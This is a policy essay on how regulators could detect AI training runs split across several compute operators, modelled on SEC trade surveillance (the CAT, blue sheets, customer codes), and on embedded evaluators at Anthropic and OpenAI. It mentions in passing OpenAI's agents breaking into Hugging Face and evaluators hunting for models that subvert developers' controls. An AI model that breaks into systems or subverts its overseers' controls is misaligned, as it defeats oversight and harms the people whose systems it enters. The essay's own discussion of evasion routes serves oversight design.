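California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of that peak, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A training run of exactly 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 chips.

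Heim and colleagues gave a higher estimate of around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At the peak speed assumed here, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, well over the threshold.

Now suppose the developer rents a third of the 32,000 chips from each of three operators. The figures are rounded.

| | Chips | Chip-hours in 90 days | Operations at 40 percent of peak | Operations at full peak |
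|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 10,700 | 23 million | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Operator B | 10,700 | 23 million | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Operator C | 10,700 | 23 million | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| All three | 32,100 | 69 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

As in the earlier example of a run split in two, no operator could tell from its own records that the run had reached the threshold, even if it assumed that its chips had worked at peak performance for all 90 days.

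Early warnings from each operator would help only a little. Egan and Heim suggested alerts when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. An operator that assumed 40 percent utilization would see the customer reach only 33 percent and would issue no alerts. An operator that assumed 100 percent utilization would see 83 percent and issue both, but the developer could avoid them by using six operators, each of which would see only 42 percent.

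A central repository could add up the three totals every week. At 40 percent utilization, the sum would pass half the threshold on day 45 and 80 percent of it on day 72, while the run was still under way. This would require few records. If nothing failed, each operator would report one allocation, one start, 12 weekly totals and one stop, for a total of 45 records from the three operators.

The developer could also use the operators one after another, renting all 32,000 chips from each for 30 days and carrying a checkpoint from one to the next. This is why Heim and colleagues wanted providers to measure the rate of computation as well as the total. Each operator could then see that the customer was computing fast enough to reach the threshold in 90 days, even though it left after 30. The rate is much less revealing when the customer uses all three operators at once, because each hosts only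 a third of the chips. Adding the operators' records together in a central repository would show the full total in both cases.

The total doesn't show what the customer was doing, however. A company that used 32,000 chips to answer users' questions would produce the same total, and so might a developer that trained several smaller models. Egan and Heim noted that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a developer's total to two to four times what the training run used. The regulator would therefore have to treat a high total as a reason to ask for telemetry and an explanation, and many of the customers it asked would have done nothing wrong.

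In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) concluded that methods requiring less communication between chips had made splitting a training run much more feasible, but they were uncertain how likely developers were to try it. They expected detection to be difficult unless providers shared information, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats that concern. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about detection.

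### One number for each customer

The repository can add up the three totals only if it knows they belong to the same customer. If the developer rents from Operator A under its own name, from Operator B through a subsidiary and from Operator C through a consultancy, the repository will show three unrelated customers at a third of the threshold each. The SEC had the same problem with schemes that used accounts at several brokers. It considered these schemes among the most harmful and thought no analysis, however sophisticated, could detect them without a customer identifier that was the same everywhere.

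A simpler securities rule, separate from the CAT, shows how a regulator could provide one. According to the SEC, anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register as a large trader. The SEC issues the trader a number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses. The rule counts trading through other people or companies that the trader controls, so a trader can't avoid registering by dividing its trades among subsidiaries. The rule also lets the SEC request records of unregistered traders if a broker knows, or has reason to know, that they trade enough to have to register.

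The Commerce Department could do the same for large users of computing power and forbid operators to allocate more than a certain number of chips to anyone without a number. Egan and Heim listed what a provider might collect to identify such a customer, including proof of incorporation, a tax number or its equivalent, and the names of the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25 percent of it. The repository would need the ownership information most, because a developer can easily set up a second company with its own tax number. Related companies could then share a parent number, and the repository would add up their use under it. If four people each owned a quarter of a company, the regulator would still have to decide whose total should include its computing.

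Ownership records can also be false, and Egan and Heim expected some customers to keep hiding behind shell companies. Because so few companies rent computing power on this scale, they suggested that a government team could investigate individual customers and carry out spot checks. A central repository would help the team decide which customers to investigate. Suppose three new companies each began renting about 10,700 chips from a different operator in the same week. Each operator would see only one of them, but the team could see all three in the repository. The companies might be unrelated, but the team would have reason to inspect them.

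## The case for records kept by operators and produced on request

The three companies in the last example would stand out in a central repository, but only because the government had also collected records on every other large customer, most of whom it had no reason to suspect. If operators kept the same records themselves, the government would see only those it asked for.

Leaving records with operators and requesting them only when needed limits both what the government learns about innocent companies and what it can lose. A thief who broke into a central repository could read the training history of every leading developer at once, rather than only the records of one operator's customers. Because operators hold those records anyway, a central repository would add a new target without removing any. The government also wouldn't have to build a large database. Each operator would pay to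 store its own records, most of which it already produces for billing.

Requests are more practical for compute than for the stock market because there are few operators. The SEC could need hundreds of requests to reconstruct one day's trading in one stock. An AI regulator could, for example, ask every large operator in an afternoon which customers had used more than 20 million chip-hours in the past 90 days. The answers would have revealed all three pieces of the run split three ways by the time it ended. Asking every month would create a central database only if the regulator kept the answers, and a law could require it to delete them once it had checked the names.

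Leaving records with operators also makes it easier to preserve telemetry, which a government might hesitate to collect because it can expose how a developer works. The hypothetical 70-day job would produce 14.5 billion readings of chip utilization. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 230 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Ten kinds of reading would take up about 2.3 terabytes. An operator could keep that much for years, and nobody outside the company would see it unless an investigator had a reason to request it.

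### How the blue sheets work

For decades, US securities regulators have relied on records that brokers produce on request. Brokers used to answer questions about trading by filling out paper forms, called blue sheets because of their color. Trading grew quickly in the late 1980s, and the SEC and the SROs replaced the forms with a single electronic format.

Before Rule 17a-25, which it proposed in 2000, the SEC had no rule of its own requiring brokers to reply electronically. The Securities Industry Association (2000), which represented brokers, called the proposal a "significant expansion" of the blue sheets' role. Its letter is the only one listed in the SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2000). Bernard L. Madoff, who pleaded guilty in 2009 to running a Ponzi scheme, chaired the committee that sent it. The SEC (2001) adopted the rule to make the replies easier to analyze in investigations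 and reconstructions of trading, and most of it took effect in August 2001.

Regulators typically ask for trades in a particular security over particular dates. The rule sets out what the broker has to send back.

| Trades covered | Contents of the reply |
|---|---|
| All trades | Security, date, amount, price, type of transaction, account number, where the trade took place, and who was on each side |
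| Customers' trades, in addition | Customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer; date the account opened; branch and representative; type of order; whether the broker acted as agent or principal |

Brokers usually have ten business days to reply to a request for records. They must also give the SEC the name and contact details of a person who handles requests, and keep those details current, according to the SEC's *Federal Register 30 Day Notice*.

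This system would not work if brokers could throw their records away. The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC decide which records brokers must make and how long they must keep them, and the SEC did this in two further rules, 17a-3 and 17a-4. It expanded both in October 2001. According to FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-80* (2001), the changes covered customer records and complaints, among other things, and required brokers to keep certain records at the office those records concerned or produce them there promptly.

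Brokers must keep for six years some of the records that a blue-sheet request can cover, which is longer than the CAT must keep its data. An investigator looking into a trade from five and a half years ago may therefore have to go to the brokers, even though the trade was once in the central database. The SEC lists access to these older trades among the things it would lose if it shut down the blue sheets.

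### What a reply leaves out

A blue-sheet reply contains only executed trades, so it cannot expose a trader who places sell orders through one broker to push the price down, buys through another and then cancels the sell orders. A rule could fix this and still rely on requests by requiring brokers to send their orders too. It would be easy to make a similar mistake with compute. If operators had to produce records only of completed jobs, a developer could avoid disclosure by stopping a run just before the end and finishing it elsewhere.

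Joining the replies from different firms is harder. Without a shared identifier, staff must match records by hand, which is slow and can introduce errors. The taxpayer number in blue-sheet replies should help staff recognize a customer who used several brokers, but only if the regulator asked those brokers. The replies also lack the CAT's account and customer codes, so staff cannot match them directly to the central records.

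A daily report from the National Securities Clearing Corporation, which processes stock trades after they take place, helps regulators decide whom to ask for records. It shows how much each of the corporation's member firms traded in each stock, and SEC staff can search it by the name of the stock. So the best example of a request system is used alongside a small central report.

### Why the blue sheets are still running

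When the SEC approved the CAT plan in 2016, it accepted that reporting the same information twice would cost brokers a significant amount. It told its staff to propose, within six months, how to remove the overlapping parts of the blue sheets once the CAT's data were good enough. It estimated the overlap would last at most two and a half years. Large brokers began reporting to the CAT in June 2020, and as of December 2026 they still have to answer blue-sheet requests.

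Brokers have complained about this repeatedly. According to the SEC's account of their letters, the FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents trading firms, called the blue sheets duplicative and costly. Citadel Securities asked the SEC to retire them. FINRA, which sends requests itself, has acknowledged long-standing concerns about the system's efficiency and design. The industry still accepts that regulators sometimes need to ask for customer information, and several groups want a new request system to replace the old one.

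The SEC has had two main reasons to wait. The CAT's customer database was not complete until July 2024, so until then it could not replace the names and addresses in blue-sheet replies. The blue sheets also cover things the CAT does not, such as customer information for trades in corporate and municipal bonds. Since the SEC ended the CAT's collection of names and addresses in January 2026, regulators have had to get them from brokers, through the blue sheets or by a manual request such as an email. The SEC therefore expects that requests may cost brokers more than it predicted in 2016, although the CAT's customer database should cost less to run.

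This history supports operator-held records. US regulators built a central store of customer identities, ran it for a short time and went back to asking brokers for them. But they kept the central store of orders and trades, and now use it to work out which brokers to ask. Experience with the blue sheets has never shown that requests are enough to monitor a whole market, and the SEC built the CAT largely because it thought they were not.

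### The same duties for compute operators

A compute version would first require operators to keep job records in one standard format. It could reasonably copy the six-year retention period from the brokers' rules and count it from the end of the job. Investigators might prefer the period to start when the developer withdraws the finished model, but an operator that only rents out chips has no way of knowing when that happens. The operator would open the record when the job started, so that failed and unfinished jobs were recorded too. It might keep telemetry for a shorter time, perhaps a year, unless the regulator ordered it to keep the readings from a particular job for longer.

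The deadline for a reply would depend on whether the job was still running. Ten business days is fine for an investigation into last year's training, but two weeks is about a sixth of a 90-day run, so the regulator might allow only two days for questions about jobs in progress. An operator with a working billing system could probably answer most of these questions sooner. As with the blue sheets, each operator would have to name someone responsible for replies.

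The most serious objection to leaving records with operators is that a developer with its own data center could edit them before handing them over. Sending the regulator a hash of each day's records would largely solve this, because the regulator could then detect any later change. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a year of daily hashes from one operator would take up less than 12 kilobytes. The operator could still enter false information when it first makes a record, but it could do that with a central repository as well.

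Inspectors would have to look for that kind of falsehood on site. They could count the chips, compare a sample of job records with the site's electricity meter and ask engineers what a particular cluster had been used for. If the chips were rented, they could also compare the operator's records with the customer's invoices. There are no such invoices when a developer runs its own data center, so inspectors would need to visit those sites more often.

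Operators would also need a reason not to lose records. If the fine for missing logs were small, an operator might rather pay it than admit to an undeclared training run. A better rule would treat chips without records as if they had all worked at peak speed on a single job during the gap. At a site with 100,000 chips of the kind in the invented record, a gap of just under 12 days would then count as a run of 10²⁶ operations. The operator would have to prove otherwise or accept the duties that come with a run of that size. Honest operators sometimes lose data too, so the rule should probably let them use backup evidence such as power readings and invoices.

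### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

An inspector who visits once a year depends heavily on the records the company has kept. In the fall of 2026, two AI developers began admitting outside evaluators for longer stays. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) made the main argument for this. Outside testers had often seen a model only shortly before its release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

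Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The company has compared the team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

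The first major result shows what a resident evaluator can find out and how much the company can still keep from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though it allowed METR to say so. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had told the public in an August report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. A private version of the report made this claim with less certainty, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the figure was to two.

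OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced narrower agreements with four organizations. Two of the four set out their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, starting in early December, to check OpenAI's own tests of its models. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The table also draws on OpenAI's description of the program, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

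| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish | Compute records |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Its findings, with redactions in set categories | Some access implied, no details given |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information | Not listed |
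| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays | Not listed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and safety documents | A report on released models only | Not listed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work goes on | Not listed |

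Anthropic comes closest to giving evaluators access to compute records. It said compute information was too commercially sensitive to publish and offered evaluators deep access to its information instead. METR may therefore see at least some compute information, although Anthropic did not specifically mention job records. The OpenAI evaluators' terms use "compute" to mean the computing power that OpenAI supplies for the evaluators' own tests.

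Critics of OpenAI's program think it gives evaluators too little access even for its stated purpose. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

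Adding job records to these arrangements would be fairly simple. An evaluator with access to the scheduler could add up the chip-hours used for a training run, compare the total with what the developer had declared, and publish whether the two matched without revealing the figures. If the evaluator searched the logs every week, the company could not infer from one more search that anyone suspected it, which partly addresses the worry that requests for records would warn the company. The company might still be able to tell what the evaluator had searched for, particularly if the evaluator used company equipment.

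The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress, would write the presence of government evaluators into law. Published summaries of the draft leave open which records these evaluators could read and what they could publish. If Congress wants them to check limits on computing power, naming job records in the text would be safer than relying on a general right of access. Congress could also require that the regulator receive the evaluators' reports without redactions. Transluce's private agreement similarly gives the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

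All of these evaluators work, or would work, at AI developers. A developer that rented chips from three operators under three names would be unlikely to have an evaluator, and no current arrangement places one at a company that only rents out chips.

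## The case for a central index with details left at the operator

A regulator could use a central index to look for a developer that has spread its work over several operators, without collecting all of the operators' records. Each operator would send the index short entries with a code for the customer, the amount of computing and a few other facts, and would keep the remaining details. If the index showed something worth investigating, the regulator would ask the operators for the customer's name and those details.

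The CAT has moved toward this arrangement since 2016, when the SEC approved a plan that would have put customers' names, addresses and tax numbers in the same system as their trading. In 2020 the SEC excused the SROs from collecting individuals' tax numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of individual Americans. In January 2026, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) extended this relief to foreigners and companies and let the SROs delete the names they had already collected. Fear of a breach and objections to government surveillance drove these changes.

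### Following a customer without a name

Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers using a code called the CAT Customer ID (CCID). The SROs worked with SEC staff and security experts from the brokerage industry to decide how to produce it.

The broker converts the customer's tax number into an interim code and sends FINRA CAT that code instead of the tax number. FINRA CAT stores the code in the CCID subsystem, a database isolated from everything else that firms report. The subsystem then converts the interim code into the CCID. Every broker gets the same interim code from the same tax number, so a customer with accounts at five brokers should have only one CCID.

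The first conversion would probably give weak protection by itself. A US tax number has nine digits, so anyone who learned the brokers' method could run all one billion possible numbers through it and look for matches. Every broker needs the method, so it is hard to keep secret. The interim codes are therefore sensitive too, and the subsystem keeps them separate from the trading records.

FINRA CAT then links the CCID to the customer's FDIDs, the account codes that brokers assign. A broker generally may not use a customer's real account number as an FDID, so the code means little to anyone outside that broker.

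| Identifier | Who creates it | Who works with it | Same at every broker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax number | The government | The broker | Yes |
| Interim code | The broker | The broker and the CCID subsystem | Yes |
| CCID | The CCID subsystem | Regulators | Yes, with exceptions |
| FDID | The broker | The broker, FINRA CAT and regulators | No |

In the earlier example of an order for 5,000 shares, Broker A reported the account as INS002. Suppose an investigator suspects the order was part of a scheme. The investigator looks up the CCID behind INS002 and sees that the same customer also has account KX77 at Broker B. The investigator can now compare the customer's orders at both brokers without knowing who the customer is. If the orders look suspicious, the investigator asks Broker A who owns INS002.

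The method is less reliable for foreign customers. A foreign customer might open one account with a passport and another with a national identity card, which would produce two CCIDs. The SEC acknowledges that this can make it harder to see the full extent of a person's trading. It has asked whether foreigners and legal entities such as companies raise different considerations. The question about legal entities is a side issue in the stock market, but it would be central to a compute index because nearly all large customers for computing are companies.

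### Asking the broker for the name

For the last step, an investigator with a list of FDIDs still has to write to each broker by hand, because blue-sheet replies don't include these codes. Industry groups instead want a request-and-response system built around FDIDs.

The Financial Information Forum, whose members include brokers, exchanges and technology vendors, complains that the blue sheets make brokers send large amounts of personal data, including Social Security numbers, unencrypted. Under the Forum's design, FINRA would run the new system. The SEC or an SRO would submit a list of FDIDs, the brokers would reply with the customers' details, and FINRA would pass the replies to the regulator that asked, which would store them. Brokers would reply in the format they previously used to report customer data to the CAT, so they could reuse software they had already written.

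SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, suggested in 2025 that requests go through the CAT itself. A regulator would submit an FDID and the dates of the trades, and the CAT's operator would forward the request to the right broker through a secure file-transfer system. The broker would send an encrypted reply to the CAT's controlled environment, where the regulator would study it.

The two designs differ most in where the names end up. In the forum's version, copies could build up at the SEC and at every SRO that sends requests. SIFMA's version keeps them in one protected system, but it is the same system the SEC has just removed them from. SIFMA's version also works only if staff cannot copy the replies out of that system. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* warns that regulators can already download large sets of CAT data into other systems, and calls for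 a secure workspace that would prevent this.

In its April 2026 review, the SEC asked 13 questions about a request-and-response system. The most important were about automation. The SEC asked whether a regulator's software could take the relevant FDIDs from the CAT, fill in the request, send it to the right brokers and attach their answers to the trading records. It also asked whether brokers' computers could reply automatically and what each side would have to build.

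Automating the requests would save a lot of typing, but it could also undo much of the benefit of removing the names. If every broker's computer answered within seconds and nobody reviewed the requests, regulators would have something close to a central database of names, spread over many machines. The SEC seems to recognize this, since it also asked whether the privacy concerns depend on how automated the process is.

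SIFMA says it first proposed this idea almost a decade ago, but progress has been slow. FINRA's chief executive raised the possibility of such a system in January 2025, and a year later the SEC urged the SROs to work on one with the industry. In March 2026 the chair of the SROs' operating committee told the SEC that FINRA was considering how one might be developed and would welcome the industry's input. SIFMA (2026) repeated its request in June.

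The SEC's latest proposal, issued on November 20, is about who should run the CAT. According to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026), the SEC would take over the system, and firms would continue to report substantially the same data. Comments are due by January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Neither account mentions a request-and-response system, and nobody appears to have built one by December 2026. The CAT is therefore good evidence that regulators can follow customers by code, but it provides very little evidence of how well a modern system for requesting names would work.

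### The proposal to drop the customer code

In 2025 the SROs, looking for ways to cut costs, requested comments on whether the CAT could do without CCIDs. They did not formally propose the change. Without CCIDs, regulators would still have seen every order and the FDID of the account behind it, but they could not have told that INS002 at one broker and KX77 at another belonged to the same customer.

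The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), itself an SRO, told the SEC in July 2025 that its exchanges needed CCIDs to carry out their regulatory duties effectively, and that it presumed other SROs did too. It added that removing the codes would cost money because the SROs and the industry would have to change their systems again. The Financial Information Forum also objected. Members of the CAT's advisory committee and other industry groups had warned that without the codes, regulators would send brokers more blue-sheet requests and other inquiries.

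The brokers' objection is informative because they help pay for the CAT and so had a reason to welcome a saving. They apparently thought the extra requests would cost them more. In its January 2026 order, the SEC agreed with them that the CCID process should be "maintained and codified", though in April it asked whether a cheaper code could serve the same purpose.

The forum has also suggested a use for CCIDs very close to what an AI regulator would need. Brokers are supposed to watch for customers who trade enough that they must register with the SEC as large traders but have not. The forum considers this ineffective because no broker can see what a customer does at other brokers. The SEC could instead add up the trading under each CCID and check whether the customer's accounts carried a large-trader number. But in March 2026 the SEC let the SROs remove those numbers from the CAT to save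 money, and a month later it asked whether the check was still possible.

### What a compute index would contain

A compute index would leave more detail with the firms than the CAT does. The CAT keeps names out of the central repository but still collects every order in detail, whereas the index would hold only weekly totals. The closest precedent for holding only totals is the daily clearing report that helps SEC staff decide which brokers should receive a blue-sheet request. The illustrative design below combines the two approaches.

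| In the central index, one row a week | Kept by the operator |
|---|---|
| Customer code | Customer's legal name, owners and contacts |
| Account code assigned by the operator | Contract and invoices |
| Operator and site | Number and type of chips |
| First and last day covered | Start, stop and restart of each job |
| Standard chip-hours | Telemetry and the customer's stated purpose |

The account code would serve the same purpose as the FDID. Operators would also have to record the code in their own systems so that they could recognize it in a request.

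The chip-hours need to be standardized because the index leaves out the type of chip. An hour on an old chip may provide a small fraction of the computation that an hour on a new one does. Operators could convert their figures into hours on a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, so an hour on a chip twice as fast would count as two hours.

The customer code could come from a two-step conversion like the CAT's. The second step would matter even more here, because publicly traded US companies print their tax numbers on the cover of their annual reports. Anyone who knew the operators' method could work out such a company's interim code from the first step directly. The second step should therefore depend on a secret key, which an office outside the AI regulator should probably hold.

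Operators could also file daily hashes of their detailed logs with the index, as they would in a system based only on requests.

### From a weekly total to a name

Suppose for now that the developer renting 10,700 chips from each of three operators for 90 days uses its own name at all three. The full run needs about 69 million chip-hours. The regulator looks into any customer that passes half of that, about 35 million, without having declared a large training run. Developers that have declared one supply their tax numbers, so the office with the key can work out their codes and the regulator can exclude them from this check. This kind of check became harder in the CAT when the large-trader numbers disappeared.

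After six weeks, the developer has used about 32 million chip-hours and nothing happens. After the seventh weekly report, the regulator's software adds up the chip-hours in the index and finds one undeclared code above the threshold.

| Customer code | Operator and site | Account code | Standard chip-hours in seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-417 | Operator A, Ohio | A-2290 | 12.6 million |
| K-417 | Operator B, Texas | TX-51 | 12.6 million |
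| K-417 | Operator C, Oregon | 88-R | 12.6 million |

An official records the reason for the inquiry, sends Operator A the account code, A-2290, and asks who the customer is and who owns the customer. Operator A looks up the account and replies within two days that it belongs to Sample Models Inc. That answer identifies the customer behind all three accounts, though the official might ask the other operators to confirm it. By then the run is on day 51, with 39 days remaining.

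The official still doesn't know what the chips are doing, so the next request is for the job records and telemetry at all three sites. If these show that the company is running a chatbot, the official closes the inquiry and deletes the replies. The regulator has learned one customer's name and nothing new about the others.

The request alerts Operator A and would also alert a developer that owned the data center. But by then the regulator already has seven weeks of totals that nobody can withdraw.

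The regulator would request names so rarely that automation would bring little benefit. If it asked for 20 names a month, an employee at the operator could read each request and question any that seemed unjustified. Automation is more attractive in the brokerage industry, which handles far too many requests for manual review to be an easy choice.

### Customers that the codes would miss or reveal

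This query worked because all three operators started from the same tax number. A foreign developer might give one operator the registration number from its home country and another the US tax number of a local branch. It would then have two codes, like a foreign investor with two CCIDs. A mistyped digit could have the same effect, because a good conversion method gives unrelated codes for nearly identical numbers. The law would have to specify which identifier to use and require operators to check it before they rent out chips on a large scale.

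Shell companies are harder to deal with. If the developer again rents partly through a subsidiary and a consultancy, the index will show three customers with 23 million chip-hours each by the end of the run, all below the 35 million that would lead to a request. A full repository with names could miss this too, but an analyst there might notice that two of the companies shared an address or a director, which the codes in the index would hide.

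A parent number, coded the same way, would link the subsidiary to the developer as long as the subsidiary had declared its owner truthfully. Their combined use would pass 35 million chip-hours in the tenth week. The consultancy would remain separate because the developer does not own it. To connect it, operators would have to ask large customers whether they were buying for someone else, and some would lie.

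Replacing customers' names with codes would not hide the largest customers very well. The CAT covers millions of investors, which makes any one person hard to identify, but the Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Suppose the press has reported that a certain developer uses all of a site with 100,000 chips. The index would show one code using about 17 million chip-hours a week at that site, and anyone who can read the index would know whose code it is. Since the code is the same at every operator, they could then see how much the developer rents from each of the others.

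The ways to keep readers from recognizing customers in the index would either make it less useful or do little to hide them. Leaving out the site would make recognition harder, but the regulator could no longer compare the totals with the number of chips at each site. Changing all the codes every three months would limit what a reader could learn from recognizing one, but a 90-day run that began halfway through a period would appear as two customers with half the total each. Rounding the chip-hours would do little harm to the index, but the largest customers are so much larger than the rest that they would still be easy to recognize.

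For these few companies, a registration number issued by the regulator may be better. It would avoid the problems with foreign identifiers and mistyped digits, and the regulator could ask about owners when the companies register. The regulator would know the companies' names from the start, but it could probably guess most of them anyway. Smaller customers could keep their codes, which would protect them much better because there are more such customers and the press seldom reports where they rent their chips.

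## Would a central store reveal what requests would miss?

A full repository and an index of weekly totals both rest on the assumption that regulators who can search every firm's records will find things they would miss by sending requests. The CAT offers the best test of that assumption, because regulators have been able to search brokers' orders there since 2020 while still being able to send blue-sheet requests.

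### What regulators have found with the CAT

The SEC first credited the CAT in an enforcement case in December 2022, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street aims to gut SEC trading surveillance*. The SEC (2022) accused Lawrence Billimek, an employee of a large asset manager, of telling an associate, Alan Williams, about the firm's big trades before they happened. Williams allegedly traded the same securities first, then closed his position after the firm's orders moved the price. The SEC said this front-running brought in at least $47 million. SEC staff used the CAT to find Williams's trades and work out how he profited from them.

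Blue sheets could probably have done much of this. Front-running leaves completed trades, and a blue-sheet reply gives their dates and prices along with the customer's name. Investigators would have had trouble knowing what to request, because the trading covered hundreds of securities over more than six years, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022). But once they suspected Williams, they could have gone to the brokers involved. It is unclear from the SEC's announcement whether staff already had a suspect when they searched the CAT. They must also have used other records for the early trades, because the scheme began by September 2016 and brokers did not start reporting to the CAT until 2020.

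A smaller case from December 2024 is better evidence for the central store. The SEC (2024) found that Zachary Stevenson of Florida had bought or sold thinly traded stocks, then placed orders he did not intend to have filled, which moved the best quoted prices in his favor. He then closed his position at a profit and cancelled the orders, making $381,718 over 21 months. Blue sheets would have shown some profitable trades but none of the cancelled orders. The case began at an SEC center that looks for suspicious patterns in trading data, so staff apparently found the scheme by searching rather than by following up a complaint.

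Stevenson sometimes used accounts at other brokers or in other people's names. The CAT's customer code would have connected his own accounts but not the borrowed ones, because the code comes from the account holder's tax number. Staff must have linked the borrowed accounts in some other way, perhaps by noticing the same pattern of orders. A compute regulator would face the same problem with a developer that rented chips through a consultancy.

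In a similar case a year later, brokers were the first to notice something. The SEC (2025) alleged that Artur Khachatryan made about $374,000 by placing orders he never meant to have filled, mostly outside regular hours, when prices are easier to move. Several brokers restricted or closed his accounts, evidently because of what they saw in their own records, but none of them could stop him from starting again elsewhere, and he carried on in accounts he opened in other people's names. The SEC did not credit the CAT in its announcement of the case, though its staff may have used it.

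Alpert, a reporter for *Barron's*, adds a third case to the two that the SEC credited to the CAT, that of a Federal Reserve bank examiner who pleaded guilty in November 2024 to trading on confidential information about banks he supervised. The CAT's advantage is harder to see in this case, because this kind of insider trading consists of completed trades, and the SEC was finding patterns in such trades before the CAT existed. Fortune (2016) reported that data mining had let the agency start nine insider-trading cases, about 7 percent of those it had brought since 2014. In one, the data helped staff spot a man who had traded ahead of at least ten deals involving Barclays, where a friend worked. The SEC could only mine data it had already gathered, so these cases support keeping some records in one place, but they don't show that the SEC needed every order in the market.

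FINRA also runs CAT data through automated surveillance programs that look for manipulation, according to Katten's *FINRA Settles First Significant CAT Reporting Enforcement Action*. Most everyday use of the CAT is probably of this kind and never appears in a press release. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, describes the CAT's trading records as regulators' only source for oversight across markets, and adds in *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors* that regulators have no workable fallback if the CAT closes. They lack one partly because FINRA shut down OATS in 2021, so their dependence on the CAT does not by itself show how much better it is.

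Cook gives less weight to another supposed advantage of a central store, that regulators can search it without warning anyone. Tip-offs have not been a significant problem for FINRA when it uses blue sheets, because brokers routinely cooperate with confidential inquiries about other people. This suggests that tip-offs might not be a significant problem with requests to cloud companies either, but it offers no such reassurance about developers that run their own data centers, since they would be asked about themselves.

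### The GameStop study

In January 2021 the price of GameStop, a chain of video game shops, rose and fell sharply while Reddit users discussed the stock. SEC staff used CAT data to study the episode and published a report on October 18. According to Shacknews' *SEC issues GameStop (GME) report on what happened in January 2021* (2021), they found that nearly 900,000 individual accounts traded the stock on January 27.

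Staff could have produced a similar count from blue sheets by asking every broker for its GameStop trades on that day and counting the accounts. By the SEC's earlier estimate, that might have taken hundreds of requests, so the CAT saved a great deal of work. The count was of accounts rather than people, because the CAT did not begin collecting customer information until 2022, so an investor who used two brokers would have been counted twice.

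The GameStop report was also slow to appear. It came out almost nine months after the event, whereas staff had reconstructed the 2010 flash crash in about five months without the CAT. The two reports are not really comparable, because much of the time presumably went into writing and review, but the GameStop report offers little evidence that the CAT speeds up such work. The law firm Goodwin (2021) dismissed it as little more than a retelling of known events with a beginner's guide to the market. The report also disappointed Commissioners Hester Peirce and Elad Roisman.

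### Whether anyone has shown the benefit

Supporters of the CAT sometimes claim more than the cases prove. In *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, Schiffrin (2025) wrote that the SEC had identified misconduct it could not have uncovered without the database. His evidence is the announcement of the front-running case, which shows that staff used the CAT but not that they needed it. Schiffrin, who works for the investor advocacy group Better Markets, also accepts that brokers and SROs already had the data. His better argument is that the SEC could not see the whole market while the records were in so many places.

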